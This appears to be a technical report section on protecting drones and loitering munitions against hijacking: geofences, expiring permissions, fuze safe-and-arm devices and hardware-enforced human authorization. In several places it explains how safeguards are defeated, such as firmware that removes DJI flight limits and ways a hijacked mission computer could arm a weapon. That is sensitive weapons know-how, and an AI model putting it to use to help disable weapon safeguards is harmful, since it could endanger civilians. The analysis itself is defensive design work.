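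In March 2022, during the war in Ukraine, the country's minister of digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked the drone maker DJI to block drones that buyers had activated in Russia, Syria or Lebanon. DJI replied that it could not deactivate individual drones, according to The Independent, but offered to geofence all of Ukraine if the government formally asked. DroneXL (2022) published the reply, in which DJI warned that the geofence would apply to every DJI drone in the country "no matter who is flying them", was "not foolproof", and would not take effect on a drone whose user did not download the new map. DJI had previously set no-fly zones over conflict areas in Iraq and Syria after the Islamic State armed its drones, according to Tom's Guide's *Ukraine asks DJI to make country 'no-fly' zone for Russian-operated drones*.

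The offer was of little use to Ukraine because its own forces were flying DJI drones. Accepting it would have grounded Ukrainian drones with up-to-date software, while Russian operators could have kept flying by staying offline.

DJI also wrote in its reply that users could not turn off the function that broadcasts the positions of the drone and its operator. Researchers had quietly shown in 2018 that this was untrue, and by May 2022 Ukrainian operators were switching the broadcast off to hide from Russian artillery, according to C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022). Drones with firmware that blocked the change began to appear around June. The broadcast is not a geofence, but the episode is a reason not to rely on a manufacturer's claims about what owners cannot change.

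Both armies used DJI drones reprogrammed to bypass the company's restrictions, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. One group of Russian volunteers wrote firmware that removes the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance. The group claimed to have modified about 200,000 drones by March 2025, and the service centres that install the firmware claimed 250,000 by the end of May. Outsiders cannot verify these numbers, but Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, considered them plausible because they amount to one or two drones a day at each of more than 400 centres.

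In January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States and replaced them with "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts the operator but the drone can still fly (DJI 2025). Britain and several EU countries had received the same update a year earlier. DJI extended the change to its remaining international markets from November 17, 2025, and planned to close its service for unlocking restricted zones in early 2026 (DJI 2025).

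DJI mainly argued that operators, not manufacturers, are responsible for where drones fly. Delays were another reason for the change. American pilots could get instant approval from the aviation authorities but then had to wait for DJI to review a separate request by hand, which held up even public safety crews. DJI reported no evidence of increased risk in Europe after the change there. The week before the American change, a small DJI drone damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). The old system was still in force, so the collision is not evidence that warnings work worse than enforced zones.

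China has relied more on prosecution. In June 2026 a court in Shenzhen sentenced a man to eight months in prison for removing flight limits from drones and selling them, according to Xinhua's *Cyber Police Crack Illegal Drone Modification Case* (2026). The same month Shanghai police announced the arrest of a programmer who had made more than 400 sales of software for defeating DJI's limits. They had also arrested a man who repeatedly flew a modified drone into the controlled airspace of Pudong airport between September 2024 and July 2025, according to Beijing News's *Drone Enters Pudong Airport's Controlled Airspace* (2026).

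This evidence shows that geofences are weak against a determined person who has the drone. They may still be useful, since nobody counts the careless pilots they turned away. An army has an advantage over DJI because it wants its own geofences to work and can discipline soldiers who remove them. But soldiers in Ukraine removed limits that got in their way, and a limit that regularly spoils missions would give an army's own technicians a reason to remove it too.

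### Limited endurance

The example munition's reach of about 67 km assumes still air. A steady 30 km/h tailwind would extend it to about 87 km, and an equal headwind would cut it to about 47 km. A hijacker who rewrote all of the munition's software could not add energy to its battery. New software might use that energy better, for instance by flying the munition at a more efficient speed, so a designer who relies on this limit should calculate it at the speed that gives the longest reach.

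The limit is dependable, but it leaves a large area within the weapon's reach. A circle with a radius of 67 km covers about 14,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Northern Ireland. With ten minutes of flight left, the area shrinks to about 870 square kilometres, which could still contain a city.

Endurance also limits only a single flight or voyage. Someone who recovers the munition with a flat battery can recharge it and launch it again, and an aircraft or ship can refuel. A short range also doesn't protect people who are already close. If a hijacker launches the munition from a depot five kilometres outside a town, it reaches the town in three minutes.

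A weapon that can land and wait may stay dangerous for far longer than its flight time. If it uses a hundred times as much power in the air as on the ground with its motor off, giving up ten minutes of flight would let it wait almost 17 hours and then attack something that was not there when it landed.

Endurance estimates can also go out of date. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers have increased the range of the Lancet loitering munition, so an estimate based on an older Lancet could be too low. The Record reported that Russian firmware for DJI drones lets them use high-capacity batteries, which means the original software had been limiting their endurance. A designer who wants a purely physical limit has to make sure that it does not depend on software rejecting a larger battery.

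### Permission that expires

An expiring permission is a signed message that allows a weapon to attack until a stated time. It may also limit attacks to a stated area. Before each attack, the weapon checks the signature and compares the expiry time with its clock. If the permission has expired, the weapon does not attack until it receives a new one.

If the operator sends a new permission every ten minutes, a hijacker who takes over the munition's steering but cannot sign permissions has at most ten minutes to attack anything. This limit holds even if the owner has not noticed the hijacking. Unlike revoking a key, letting a permission lapse does not require the owner to get a message through to the munition.

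The munition needs a clock that a hijacker cannot turn back, so a security-chip counter that starts at launch and only runs forwards is better than time from civil GPS.

If the mission software checks whether a munition's permission to operate is still valid, anyone who can replace that software can remove the check. A stronger design includes in the permission something the munition needs, such as the key that decrypts its target-recognition software, and has the security chip erase the key when the permission expires. A hijacker would then have to supply the missing software, unless they had copied the decrypted version while the permission was valid.

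Renewal makes the weapon dependent on whoever grants it and on the link that carries it. An enemy who jams the link for ten minutes disarms the munition, and one who attacks the issuing server may disarm thousands at once. Ukraine's military intelligence claimed such an attack on the servers behind the software that Russian forces use to modify DJI drones and, according to Kyiv Post, said the Russians had lost access to their drones. The claim comes from the attackers, but it illustrates the danger of running a fleet from one server.

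Requiring a permission does not stop an attacker who can issue it. If a compromised planner also handles renewals, it can keep sending the munition valid permissions.

### Mines that stop working

Governments have already agreed to make some land mines expire, under *Amended Protocol II* (1996) of the United Nations' Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The United States and Ukraine are both parties to the protocol, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

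The protocol's strictest rules on expiry cover anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. At least 90% of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

The backup is self-deactivation, which the protocol defines as the "irreversible exhaustion" of a component that the mine needs, such as a battery. This complements self-destruction well in a mine with a battery-powered fuze. If the battery dies early, the mine may fail to destroy itself, but it also stops working. A dead battery therefore doesn't cause the kind of common-cause failure that engineers worry about, in which one event defeats several safeguards that they had counted as independent.

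Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standard, unless the army keeps them in a marked area with fencing or similar protection, has troops monitor it, and clears the mines before abandoning it. An army that loses the area to an enemy attack is excused from these duties for as long as it cannot carry them out. Governments could also postpone the standard by up to nine years for mines they had already made. Scattered mines aimed at vehicles need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". In 2006 talks on these and other mines, limits on their "active life" were among the most controversial issues, according to the United Nations.

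These rules are meant to protect civilians after the fighting has moved on, not to prevent commandeering, but an enemy can't use a mine that has stopped working. The protocol also sets numerical limits on failure. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which excludes mines, sets no such limits.

The periods would have to be far shorter for a loitering munition, since a hijacker needs minutes rather than months. A comparable rule might allow no more than one in 1,000 munitions that land intact to work a day after launch. If an army fired 10,000 munitions and 200 landed intact, most likely none of those 200 would still work. An ordinary rechargeable battery would not meet the protocol's definition, because it can be recharged after it runs flat. A single-use battery would come closer. Someone who finds the munition could still replace the dead component or salvage the explosive, so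 the rule would mainly stop people who lack the parts or the skill.

Another weakness of the protocol as a model is that it requires governments to design and build mines to these figures but sets up no inspections to check whether the mines achieve them.

### When the plan changes

The main military objection to these limits is that plans change faster than operators can update the limits. Suppose a commander launches 30 munitions at a column of vehicles and restricts them to a square five kilometres across. The column turns off the road and stops one kilometre outside the square, and enemy jamming prevents the operator from sending a new boundary. The munitions circle until their batteries run out, and the column survives.

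The cost depends on how often this happens. If the target leaves the area on one mission in ten, and jamming blocks the new boundary half the time, the army wastes 5% of its munitions. That adds about $1,000 to the cost of each $20,000 munition, not counting the harm that the surviving vehicles do. The Pentagon has already accepted part of this cost, because Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to get further input before continuing an engagement beyond the intended time or area.

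A commander can reduce the waste by drawing a larger square or approving a second area before launch, but either change also gives a hijacker a larger area in which to use the weapon. A radio override would be more flexible, but it creates a new order that an enemy can try to forge. If the override needs approval from a distant headquarters, soldiers may have to wait for it, as DJI's customers did, and the delay could do more harm.

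The objection is much stronger for some weapons than for others. When a loitering munition holds its fire, its operator loses a $20,000 weapon and a chance to strike. An air defence battery whose permission lapses during a communications failure may leave a base undefended during a missile attack, so it needs permissions that last for days or a crew that can renew them on the spot. Weapons in storage are the easiest case because they are not needed immediately. Keeping them inoperable until someone issues a permission has little downside beyond some added preparation time.

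Designers can also make limits easier to tighten than to loosen. The munition could accept a single valid order to shrink its area or shorten its time, but require two officers' keys to extend either. An enemy who stole one key could then ground the munition but could not send it outside its existing area. However, a commander who urgently needed to extend the area would have to find a second officer.

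## Fuzes that arm only after physical signs of launch

A hijacker who controls where a munition flies still needs the fuze to set off the warhead. The fuze's safe-and-arm device prevents this until it detects physical signs of launch. Engineers developed these devices to prevent accidents, but they can also obstruct a hijacker because well-designed devices do not rely on the mission software.

### How a safe-and-arm device works

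Most fuzes from the First World War and earlier had a single safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to exploding accidentally, according to DEVCOM Armaments Center's *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a presentation by an Army fuze engineer. The rule that a fuze must detect two independent signs of launch before it arms began with fuzes of the Second World War.

The main explosive in a warhead is fairly hard to set off, so the fuze starts with a small charge and passes the detonation along a chain of explosives. Fowler (1999), in *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles*, describes two ways to keep this chain safe, drawing on 30 years of work at the Navy's weapons laboratory in China Lake, California. In the older design, heat, a knock or static electricity can set off the first charge, so a mechanical barrier keeps an accidental detonation from reaching the other explosives. Arming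 the fuze moves the barrier aside.

Newer electronic devices contain no sensitive explosive and need no barrier. Only a specific, very powerful electrical pulse can start the detonation, so the device is safe as long as the capacitor that supplies the pulse is empty. Switches break the path between the power supply and the capacitor. At least one of them has to keep switching on and off to let energy through, so a stuck switch cannot arm the fuze.

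Both designs need at least two independent safety features, each released by a different arming environment (a physical condition of launch or flight, such as acceleration or air pressure). The fuze must sense at least one of these environments after the weapon has begun to move. Janow writes in *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)* that speed and acceleration do not count as different environments. The review board is an independent panel that certifies the Army's fuzes.

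One of Fowler's examples is a missile fuze with two locks on a rotor, which holds the detonators out of line with the other explosives. At launch, the missile's electrical power withdraws the first lock. A probe then extends into the airflow, and air pressure releases the second lock once the missile is flying fast enough. The rotor turns slowly, which delays arming until the missile is a safe distance from the launch crew. The Army's board sets that distance at the point where the crew has a one-in-10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment with an even chance of breaking exposed skin.

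Launch acceleration is an almost ideal arming environment for a missile, because the missile undergoes nothing else like it. From 1957 onwards, the Navy put into service more than 175,000 Mark Series safe-and-arm devices, which relied on launch acceleration. Fowler reported that none had suffered a safety failure.

### The limits in MIL-STD-1316

The US military's safety standard for fuzes is MIL-STD-1316. Revision F dates from August 18, 2017, and work on revision G has started, according to *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026). *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (US Military, 2023) confirmed that revision F was still valid. The NATO counterpart is STANAG 4187. The alliance issued its current version in June 2022, along with a companion publication, AOP-4187.

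The limits below come from the older revision, *MIL-STD-1316E*. The Army's 2024 presentation, which lists revision F among its references, gives the same figures.

| Phase | Fuzes that may arm too early | Fuzes that may explode too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the munition leaves its launch tube, if it has one | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
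| From then until safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As few as practical |

The first row covers years of storage, transport and handling, when people are often close to the weapon. Nobody can confirm a rate of one in a million by testing finished fuzes. Even the Mark Series record of zero failures in 175,000 devices is statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as one in 58,000.

Two independent features make the target easier to demonstrate. If each fails once in 1,000 times, both fail together once in a million:

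1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Engineers can demonstrate a rate of one in 1,000 with about 3,000 trials and no failures. But they can multiply the two rates only if the features fail independently. Suppose that a tenth of each feature's failures come from a cause that disables both:

1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

The remaining independent failures add less than one in a million to the failure rate, so the fuze fails about 100 times as often as the standard allows. An army with 10,000 of these fuzes should expect about one such failure. If the features were independent, it would have a 1% chance of seeing any. A third feature would hardly help if the same cause disabled that one too.

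In Fowler's example, a fuze received separate signals for separate launch events, but each signal was just a steady voltage on a wire, so one stray voltage could imitate all of them. Janow (2012) explained in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* that draft requirements for revision F called for designs that minimize the potential for such common-cause failures.

A fuze's calculated failure rate depends on how well its possible causes of failure have been identified, and some are hard to foresee. Fowler recounts a case in which a technician accidentally hardened a launch latch during heat treatment and did not report it. The latch developed tiny cracks and broke in drop and safety tests, although the unit had met all the requirements of the standard test series.

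### Why the fuze has to sense launch itself

A fuze may need its own accelerometer even if the munition already carries one for guidance, as many do. *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018), from the Army's fuze management office, presents fuze engineers with a design that relies on the guidance accelerometer. After the launch signal, the munition's guidance processor confirms to the fuze that this accelerometer has measured several seconds of strong acceleration. The quiz states that this is not a valid arming environment and asks why. One of the suggested answers is that the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly.

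Fowler objects to fuzes that rely on the guidance computer to report launch, because they cannot distinguish a report of a real launch from a signal generated by "an out-of-control computer". The guidance computer would also have to meet the one-in-a-million limit, which is usually too expensive. It is cheaper to put the sensors inside the fuze and keep the computer out of the decision. The draft of revision F required designers to isolate the safety features from the munition's other processes. Any component they could not isolate, including software, had to meet the fuze standard.

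As an exception, the Army board's guidelines allow raw sensor readings to pass through the guidance computer if the computer does not modify them, although the board prefers separate sensors. This is reasonable for preventing accidents, but it is weaker protection against commandeering, because an attacker who has taken over the computer can alter the readings. Fowler describes a safer arrangement in which each signal carries coded information from the sensor, so that the fuze can check it. A malfunctioning computer must not be able to produce the code.

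The rule also limits what a signed but malicious update can do. Suppose such an update commands munitions to explode while they are still in the depot. The mission software can falsely report a launch, but a fuze with its own sensors detects no acceleration or airflow and stays safe. The owner's signature doesn't help the attacker arm the fuze, which responds only to physical signs of launch. If the fuze relied on the mission computer's report, the same update could destroy the depot.

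The protection works only if the update cannot change the fuze's own program. Electronics and software have replaced most of the mechanical parts in modern fuzes, according to *Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes* (Barth, 2026). If technicians can reprogram the fuze through the mission computer, an attacker who controls that computer may be able to reprogram it too.

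### Accidents and deliberate attacks

The one-in-a-million figure covers accidents, not deliberate attacks. A feature's failure rate of one in 1,000 reflects how often drops, heat, faulty parts and similar mishaps defeat it. An enemy's engineers can study both features in a captured fuze and work on each until they defeat it.

Multiplying the two rates therefore makes no sense. A team skilled enough to defeat the first feature is probably skilled enough to defeat the second, so the enemy's skill is a common cause of both failures. For example, if the team has a 60% chance of defeating the first and, having done so, an 80% chance of defeating the second, its chance of defeating both is 48%. The true figures may differ, but they don't depend on how often the features fail by accident.

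When engineers calculate a fuze's accident rate, they can assign a 100% chance of failure to software too complex to analyse and check whether the other features keep the total within the limit. DEVCOM Armaments Center recommends this for software-controlled triggers. A designer worried about commandeering can likewise assume that an enemy already controls the mission computer. The fuze still meets its accident limit of one in a million if both safety features work without the computer, but if one depends on it, only the other is left and the rate rises to one in 1,000.

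Fuze engineers also test what happens when a safety feature is missing. The Army board's definition of independence requires that the "failure or subversion" of one feature not affect the others. In one case, testers shook and tumbled a fuze with a lock removed to see whether the remaining feature held. Such a test is useful whether a lock is missing because of a factory mistake or sabotage. But shaking and tumbling imitate rough handling, not an enemy trying to defeat the remaining feature. Revision F covers cybersecurity only in advisory guidance, according to its foreword, which Lalbahadur reproduced.

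### A stolen weapon arms normally

MIL-STD-1316 is meant to ensure that a weapon arms only after a real launch, whoever launches it. If enemy soldiers capture the example munition in its launcher and fire it normally, the acceleration and airflow release both safety features and the warhead arms. The same happens if a compromised planner has sent the munition to the wrong target. A hijacker who takes over the munition in mid-flight doesn't have to defeat the safety features, because they have already released.

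The arming delay doesn't help much either. A munition that arms 200 metres from its launcher covers that distance in about seven seconds at cruising speed. A hijacker can then turn it around and attack the crew that launched it. Preventing an unauthorized person from using a working munition requires a different safeguard, such as a coded lock on the firing circuit.

The fuze is more of an obstacle to someone who salvages parts. Fowler notes that a safe-and-arm device approved for one weapon is often unusable in another, because the launch conditions differ. If soldiers move a warhead and fuze from a fast missile to a slow drone, the drone may never accelerate enough to arm the fuze, though they could still fit their own.

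### Slow and hovering drones

Fuzes for small drones are hard to design because the drones accelerate so gently. Fowler pointed out that an acceleration sensor is no use as an arming device on a munition that never exceeds 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity. If the example munition takes off under its own power and reaches 100 km/h in four seconds, it averages about 0.7 g, which is about what a munition experiences in the back of a car that brakes hard.

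Airflow is not a much better sign of launch. A munition flying at 100 km/h meets the same wind as one carried on the outside of a truck on a motorway, and a drone with rotors can hover with no steady airflow. A change in height doesn't prove launch either, because a munition's height also changes when soldiers drive it up a mountain. Bombs also experience few distinctive conditions after release, and Fowler found that their fuzes tend to be much more complex than those of guided missiles.

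Designers can compensate for weak signs by combining them. Fowler recommends that a fuze accept each arming condition only within a short period and in a set order. A fuze might require release from the launcher, then airflow within five seconds, then a climb of 50 metres within the next 20 seconds. A truck journey might produce any one of these conditions but is unlikely to produce all three in that order.

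This works against accidents, but it may not protect a commandeered drone, because the drone's mission software controls the motors. Even if malicious software cannot fake a launch well enough to arm a well-designed fuze, it may be able to make the drone take off. The takeoff would produce every sign of launch, and the fuze would arm as designed. Fowler advises against arming conditions that result directly from an action within the weapon, since that action might occur by accident. On a drone that can launch itself, almost every condition of flight results from such an action.

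Storing drones without batteries would prevent this, as would a pin that keeps the fuze safe until a soldier removes it. Neither would help once a crew has prepared the drone for use.

Many operators also want a drone to return with its warhead if it finds no target, so the fuze has to become safe again before anyone approaches. Both reasons make it attractive to let the operator arm the warhead by remote command. Janow described the Army board's preferred approach to command arming in other munitions, mainly medium-calibre shells that explode in the air. The fuze has to sense the conditions of launch before a command can arm it. On a drone, a forged command would then work only during a real flight, and malicious software that made the drone take off would still need the command. If the command replaces the launch sensors instead of adding to them, anyone who can send a valid command over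 the communication link can arm the warhead.

### Standard fuzes for small drones

The Pentagon is trying to arm small drones quickly and in large numbers. According to Ostar-Exel and Picinic, a July 2025 memorandum requires weapon review boards to respond within 30 days to requests to arm these drones. Their August 2026 presentation also lists JOTP-057, a new set of American guidelines for remotely controlled fuzes, and STANAG 4809, a parallel NATO standard. NATO planned to ratify the standard in September. The American guidelines cover fuzes for armed drones that must be safe and recoverable.

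The U.S. Army also wants soldiers to be able to attach different warheads to different drones. Its *Lethal Unmanned Aerial Systems* compares the Army's solution, the Picatinny Common Lethality Integration Kit (CLIK), to the standard rail that holds scopes on rifles. DEVCOM Armaments Center's *Design Standard for Picatinny Common Lethality Integration Kit (CLIK)* (2025) gives each warhead two separate signals, one to arm and one to fire. The operator sends these commands with physical switches, and they reach the drone over a network. The standard leaves the details of that network connection to a future version.

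Two signals protect against a single faulty wire, but both come from the same interface on the drone. Someone who took over that interface might be able to send both, so the two safeguards could fail from a common cause. Under the standard, these signals are only part of a warhead's safety, and any further safeguards are up to the developer. Its applicable documents include the Pentagon's general standard on system safety, but not MIL-STD-1316. The Army's review board still reviews fuzes for armed drones. Whether a hijacker could arm a CLIK warhead by sending commands therefore depends largely on what the warhead's own fuze has to sense before it arms.

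*Drone Dominance 'R' Us* (Barth, August 2026) describes the HEX, an electronic safe-and-arm device that is the Army's model for such a fuze. It arms in a sequence of steps and guides the operator through them on video goggles. It also recognises which warhead a soldier has attached and adjusts its safety and firing settings to match. This is convenient, but it requires more software than fixed settings would, and that software could contain errors.

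Interchangeable parts also conflict with the way the Army has certified fuzes. In 2011 the board's chief warned that a certificate covered one configuration in one application, and that some contractors and officials had wrongly implied otherwise to potential customers. One goal of CLIK is to let soldiers combine warheads and drones without a certification for each combination. A fuze that must work on both fast and hovering drones can rely only on conditions the two share, so it may be unable to use the most distinctive signs of launch.

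The National Armaments Consortium, a group of more than 1,200 companies, universities and other organizations, is helping the Army develop common fuzes, according to DefenseScoop's *Armaments consortium to help speed, standardize drone fuze production* (2026). The consortium's director, Ben Harris, expected the government to insist on safety and companies to object when a requirement slowed production. He thought that modified versions of proven systems could be ready in 12 months, but that new fuzes for larger munitions would be more complicated.

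Some products are already available. In *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*, Terrill (2026) reported that five companies had won a prize for cheap, mass-producible munitions under the Pentagon's $1.1 billion Drone Dominance program. In *Vector introduces ready-to-go one-way attack drone*, Terrill (2026) reported that in November the company introduced an attack drone that comes with an electronic safe-and-arm device and a remote control.

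A common fuze could give cheap drones better protection than their makers would design on their own, because the Army can afford to test one design far more thoroughly than dozens. But an enemy would also have only one design to study, and any flaw it found could affect every drone that carried the fuze, even drones from different companies that had nothing else in common.

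## Human authorization built into hardware

A fuze that arms only after launch cannot identify who launched the weapon. Hardware-level human authorization addresses this gap by preventing the weapon from firing without a human act that its mission software cannot imitate. The idea began with the coded locks on American nuclear weapons.

### Buttons, policies and off-switches

An operator may have to confirm an attack by clicking a button on the control station's screen. If software draws the button and registers the click, anyone who hijacks that software can fake the click. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that a software change might be all it takes to turn a weapon that waits for a "go" signal into a fully autonomous one. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for a ban on such weapons.

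A policy requiring human approval for every attack constrains the people who follow it, but not a hijacked computer. An off-switch can stop a weapon that is already active if someone notices the problem in time.

| Arrangement | If a hijacker controls the mission computer | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation button drawn by software | Software can fake or skip the confirmation | Depends on the software |
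| Policy requiring human approval | The policy has no effect on the computer | Depends on the software |
| Off-switch | The owner can stop the weapon if the switch bypasses the computer | The weapon stays enabled |
| Hardware-level human authorization | The weapon cannot fire without a person's approval | The weapon becomes disabled when any existing approval expires |

Hardware-level authorization keeps a weapon disabled until someone permits it to fire, whereas a weapon with an off-switch stays enabled until someone halts it. Suppose the example munition is approaching a truck when the operator realises that the truck is an ambulance. If the munition has only an off-switch, the operator has to send a halt order, and the patients could die if jamming blocks it. The operator of a munition that needs permission to fire can withhold permission, which works even when communications are jammed.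 However, jamming would also stop the operator from authorizing a strike if the truck were carrying ammunition.

Rules about "control" do not always distinguish the ability to authorize a system's actions from the ability to stop them. For example, the White House memorandum of June 2026 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a working off-switch would provide.

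The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that unmanned systems have an abort function and return to a safe state when communications fail unexpectedly for a set time. A timer that triggers this return makes a weapon behave more like one that needs permission to keep operating, as long as the mission software cannot reset the timer. As an example of a badly chosen safe state, the guide describes an uncrewed boat whose steering cable snapped, causing it to spin in circles until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests that designers could have added a remote shut-off switch.

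A weapon also needs a rule for when the link returns. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argued in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a weapon should lose permissions immediately and regain them slowly. Otherwise an enemy could pause its jamming for a few seconds and exploit the moment the weapon regains full permissions.

### Cryptographic arming, step by step

Cryptographic arming, the coded lock on a weapon's firing circuit, counts as human authorization only if a person must act to produce the code. If a server signed every request automatically, the weapon could be armed without anyone's approval.

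The example munition could work like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a separate arming circuit between the battery and the part of the fuze that fires the warhead. The circuit has a permanent identity number, and before launch the crew loads the public keys of the people entitled to approve attacks. The mission computer can pass messages to the circuit but cannot change its program or close its switch.
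2. When the munition finds a target, the arming circuit generates a random number that it will use only once, called a challenge. The mission computer transmits the challenge to the operator.
3. The operator has a small device that holds a private key. Its screen shows the munition's identity, the area of the attack and the time when the approval will expire. The operator presses a physical button, and the device signs these details together with the challenge:

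   signature = Sign(private key, challenge ‖ identity ‖ area ‖ expiry time)

4. The arming circuit checks the signature. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just issued, that the identity is its own, that the munition is inside the area and that the approval has not expired. If everything matches, it closes the switch.
5. When the approval expires, the circuit opens the switch, drains any stored firing energy and discards the challenge. Any further attempt needs a new approval.

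The challenge prevents an enemy from reusing a recorded approval, because the recording contains an old number. The identity prevents an enemy from using one munition's approval to arm another. The button must be wired to the signing chip so that the device's own software cannot simulate a press. Otherwise, malicious software could approve attacks without a human.

This arrangement would keep the malicious update that makes a stored drone take off on its own from detonating the warhead. The takeoff might release the fuze's launch locks, but the firing circuit would still lack an approval. The drone could do some damage by crashing into something, though far less than its warhead would.

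The time limit is easier to enforce than the area. Suppose the operator approves an attack inside a square 500 metres wide for the next 90 seconds. A counter in the arming circuit can measure 90 seconds without outside input, but to enforce the area, the circuit also needs the munition's position. If that comes from the mission computer, a hijacker who controls the computer can supply a false position. The munition can fly 2.5 km in 90 seconds, so the hijacker could strike anywhere within about 20 square kilometres. A separate navigation receiver would make this harder but would add cost, and an enemy might be able to spoof it too.

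The authorization circuit cannot distinguish one target from another. Approval closes the same switch whether the target is a tank or the house next to it. The mission software still steers the dive, so compromised software could steer the weapon into the house after a person has approved an attack on the tank.

An enemy who captures a munition could eventually bypass or replace its arming circuit in a laboratory. The circuit should therefore be inside a tamper-detecting enclosure, preferably as part of the fuze. The process for loading public keys also needs protection, because anyone who can add a key can appoint a new approver.

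### What exists and what is still a proposal

No conventional weapon is publicly known to combine all these features, but several exist separately. People log in to websites with small security keys that sign a one-time challenge when touched. Combat aircraft have long had a hardware permission signal for their weapons. The US Air Force's *System Performance Specification for the BRU-55/A and BRU-57/A Smart Bomb Racks* (1998) requires "release consent" from the aircraft before a rack performs any safety-critical function, such as releasing a bomb. The consent signal and the data use separate interfaces.

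Release consent is a signal from the aircraft, and it does not prove that a person approved the release. Designers can connect it to a button under the pilot's thumb in a piloted aircraft, but a computer might generate it in an uncrewed one.

Hardware can also fix a weapon's identity. Under the American standard for connecting weapons to aircraft, the wiring of the connector's pins sets each weapon's address, according to Holtic's *Chapter 6. MIL-STD-1760*, a chip maker's tutorial. This stops the aircraft's computer from mistakenly firing the weapon on the right wing instead of the one on the left.

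Spider, which the US Army introduced in 2009 as an alternative to land mines, may be the closest fielded example of human control over each shot. An operator watches for alerts from up to 63 control units, each with as many as six grenade launchers, and decides when to fire. But according to C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018), early reports indicated that the munitions could also be set to detonate automatically when something triggered their sensors. If those reports were right, human control was a setting that Spider's hardware did not enforce.

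The Department of Defense guide recommends much of what cryptographic arming needs. Designers should isolate a weapon's firing power until someone intends to fire, and each weapon should respond only to commands that contain its own identifier. Arming and firing should each require a separate validated message, produced by a separate action. The two messages should not both originate on the launching platform. If communications fail, approvals for previously selected targets should expire.

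But the guide is advisory and does not always require a human to authorize firing. The messages come from a "control entity", which the guide defines as a human or software. Weapons may fire with human consent, or with the consent of a control entity under criteria that an operator set or verified. Messages from two programs could therefore satisfy the rule about separate messages. The guide is still stricter than its 2007 predecessor, which had nothing to ensure a human in the loop at any level, according to a 2019 briefing published by NDIA, a defence industry association.

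The other parts are proposals, and their authors had different aims:

- Gubrud and Altmann proposed physical keys for the operator and the commander, without which the weapon would not work. A tamper-proof "glass box" would store a digital fingerprint of the record of each attack, so that inspectors could later check that a person had ordered it. The keys could prevent an unauthorized attack, but the glass box could only provide evidence afterwards.
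- *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) proposed that a weapon continuously generate coded keys for a specific target until it neutralizes the target or aborts the attack. Some of its rules let the weapon attack without asking anyone, so the keys do not guarantee human authorization.
- The Modern War Institute essay proposed tying each authorization to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the navigation data or the version of the software changed, the authorization would lapse.
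- *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposed dedicated hardware inside the weapon that enforces a refusal or a revocation even when communications are down. For some classes of attack, a commander and a legal officer would each have to give permission.

A revocation still has to get past any jamming before the hardware can enforce it.

### Split authority

Split authority means that no single person can authorize an attack. The arming circuit could hold the public keys of three officers and require valid signatures from any two of them. If an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each officer, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least two signatures is:

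3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The first term is the probability that exactly two officers are compromised, which can happen in three ways, and the second is the probability that all three officers are compromised. The sum is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single officer.

Requiring more signatures also makes it harder for the owner to use the weapon. The last column of this table assumes that each officer has a 20% chance of being unreachable when the request arrives, again independently of the others.

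| Rule | Chance that an attacker gets enough signatures | Chance that the owner cannot |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 10% | 20% |
| Both of two officers | 1% | 36% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Requiring approval from any two of three officers is better on both counts than relying on a single officer, because the third officer can stand in for a missing one. It may be slower, though, since two people have to study the request before the munition can proceed.

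These figures depend on the officers failing independently. Suppose all three rely on the same display to tell them what they are approving, and an attacker has a 10% chance of falsifying it. The false display could persuade all three honest officers to sign, so the attacker's chance of success returns to about 10%, or 12.5% if the attacker can also try to compromise the officers separately. Adding more officers would not help, because they would rely on the same display.

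The officers therefore need different sources of information. One might watch the munition's video while another checks the coordinates against a separately maintained map of friendly forces. Giving them different jobs is not enough, because the same computer-generated summary could deceive both a commander and a legal officer. Rank can also undermine independence if a junior officer signs because the commander already has.

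### Trusting the screen

Requiring an operator's signature prevents a wrong attack only if the operator sees accurate information about what they are signing. If the control station displays an enemy truck but sends the signing device the coordinates of a hospital, the operator will unknowingly give a valid signature to an attack on the hospital. The signing device should therefore have its own screen and show the details directly from the message it is about to sign.

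This protects against altered coordinates but not against false evidence about what is at those coordinates. A screen might correctly show a square on a map, but the operator also has to know whether the vehicles inside it are hostile. That information may come from the munition's camera through the mission computer that the hijacker controls. The Department of Defense guide recommends preventing false status displays and showing safety information on an independent display, but information about the weapon's state does not identify its target. An AI adviser could also mislead the operator without falsifying anything on the screen.

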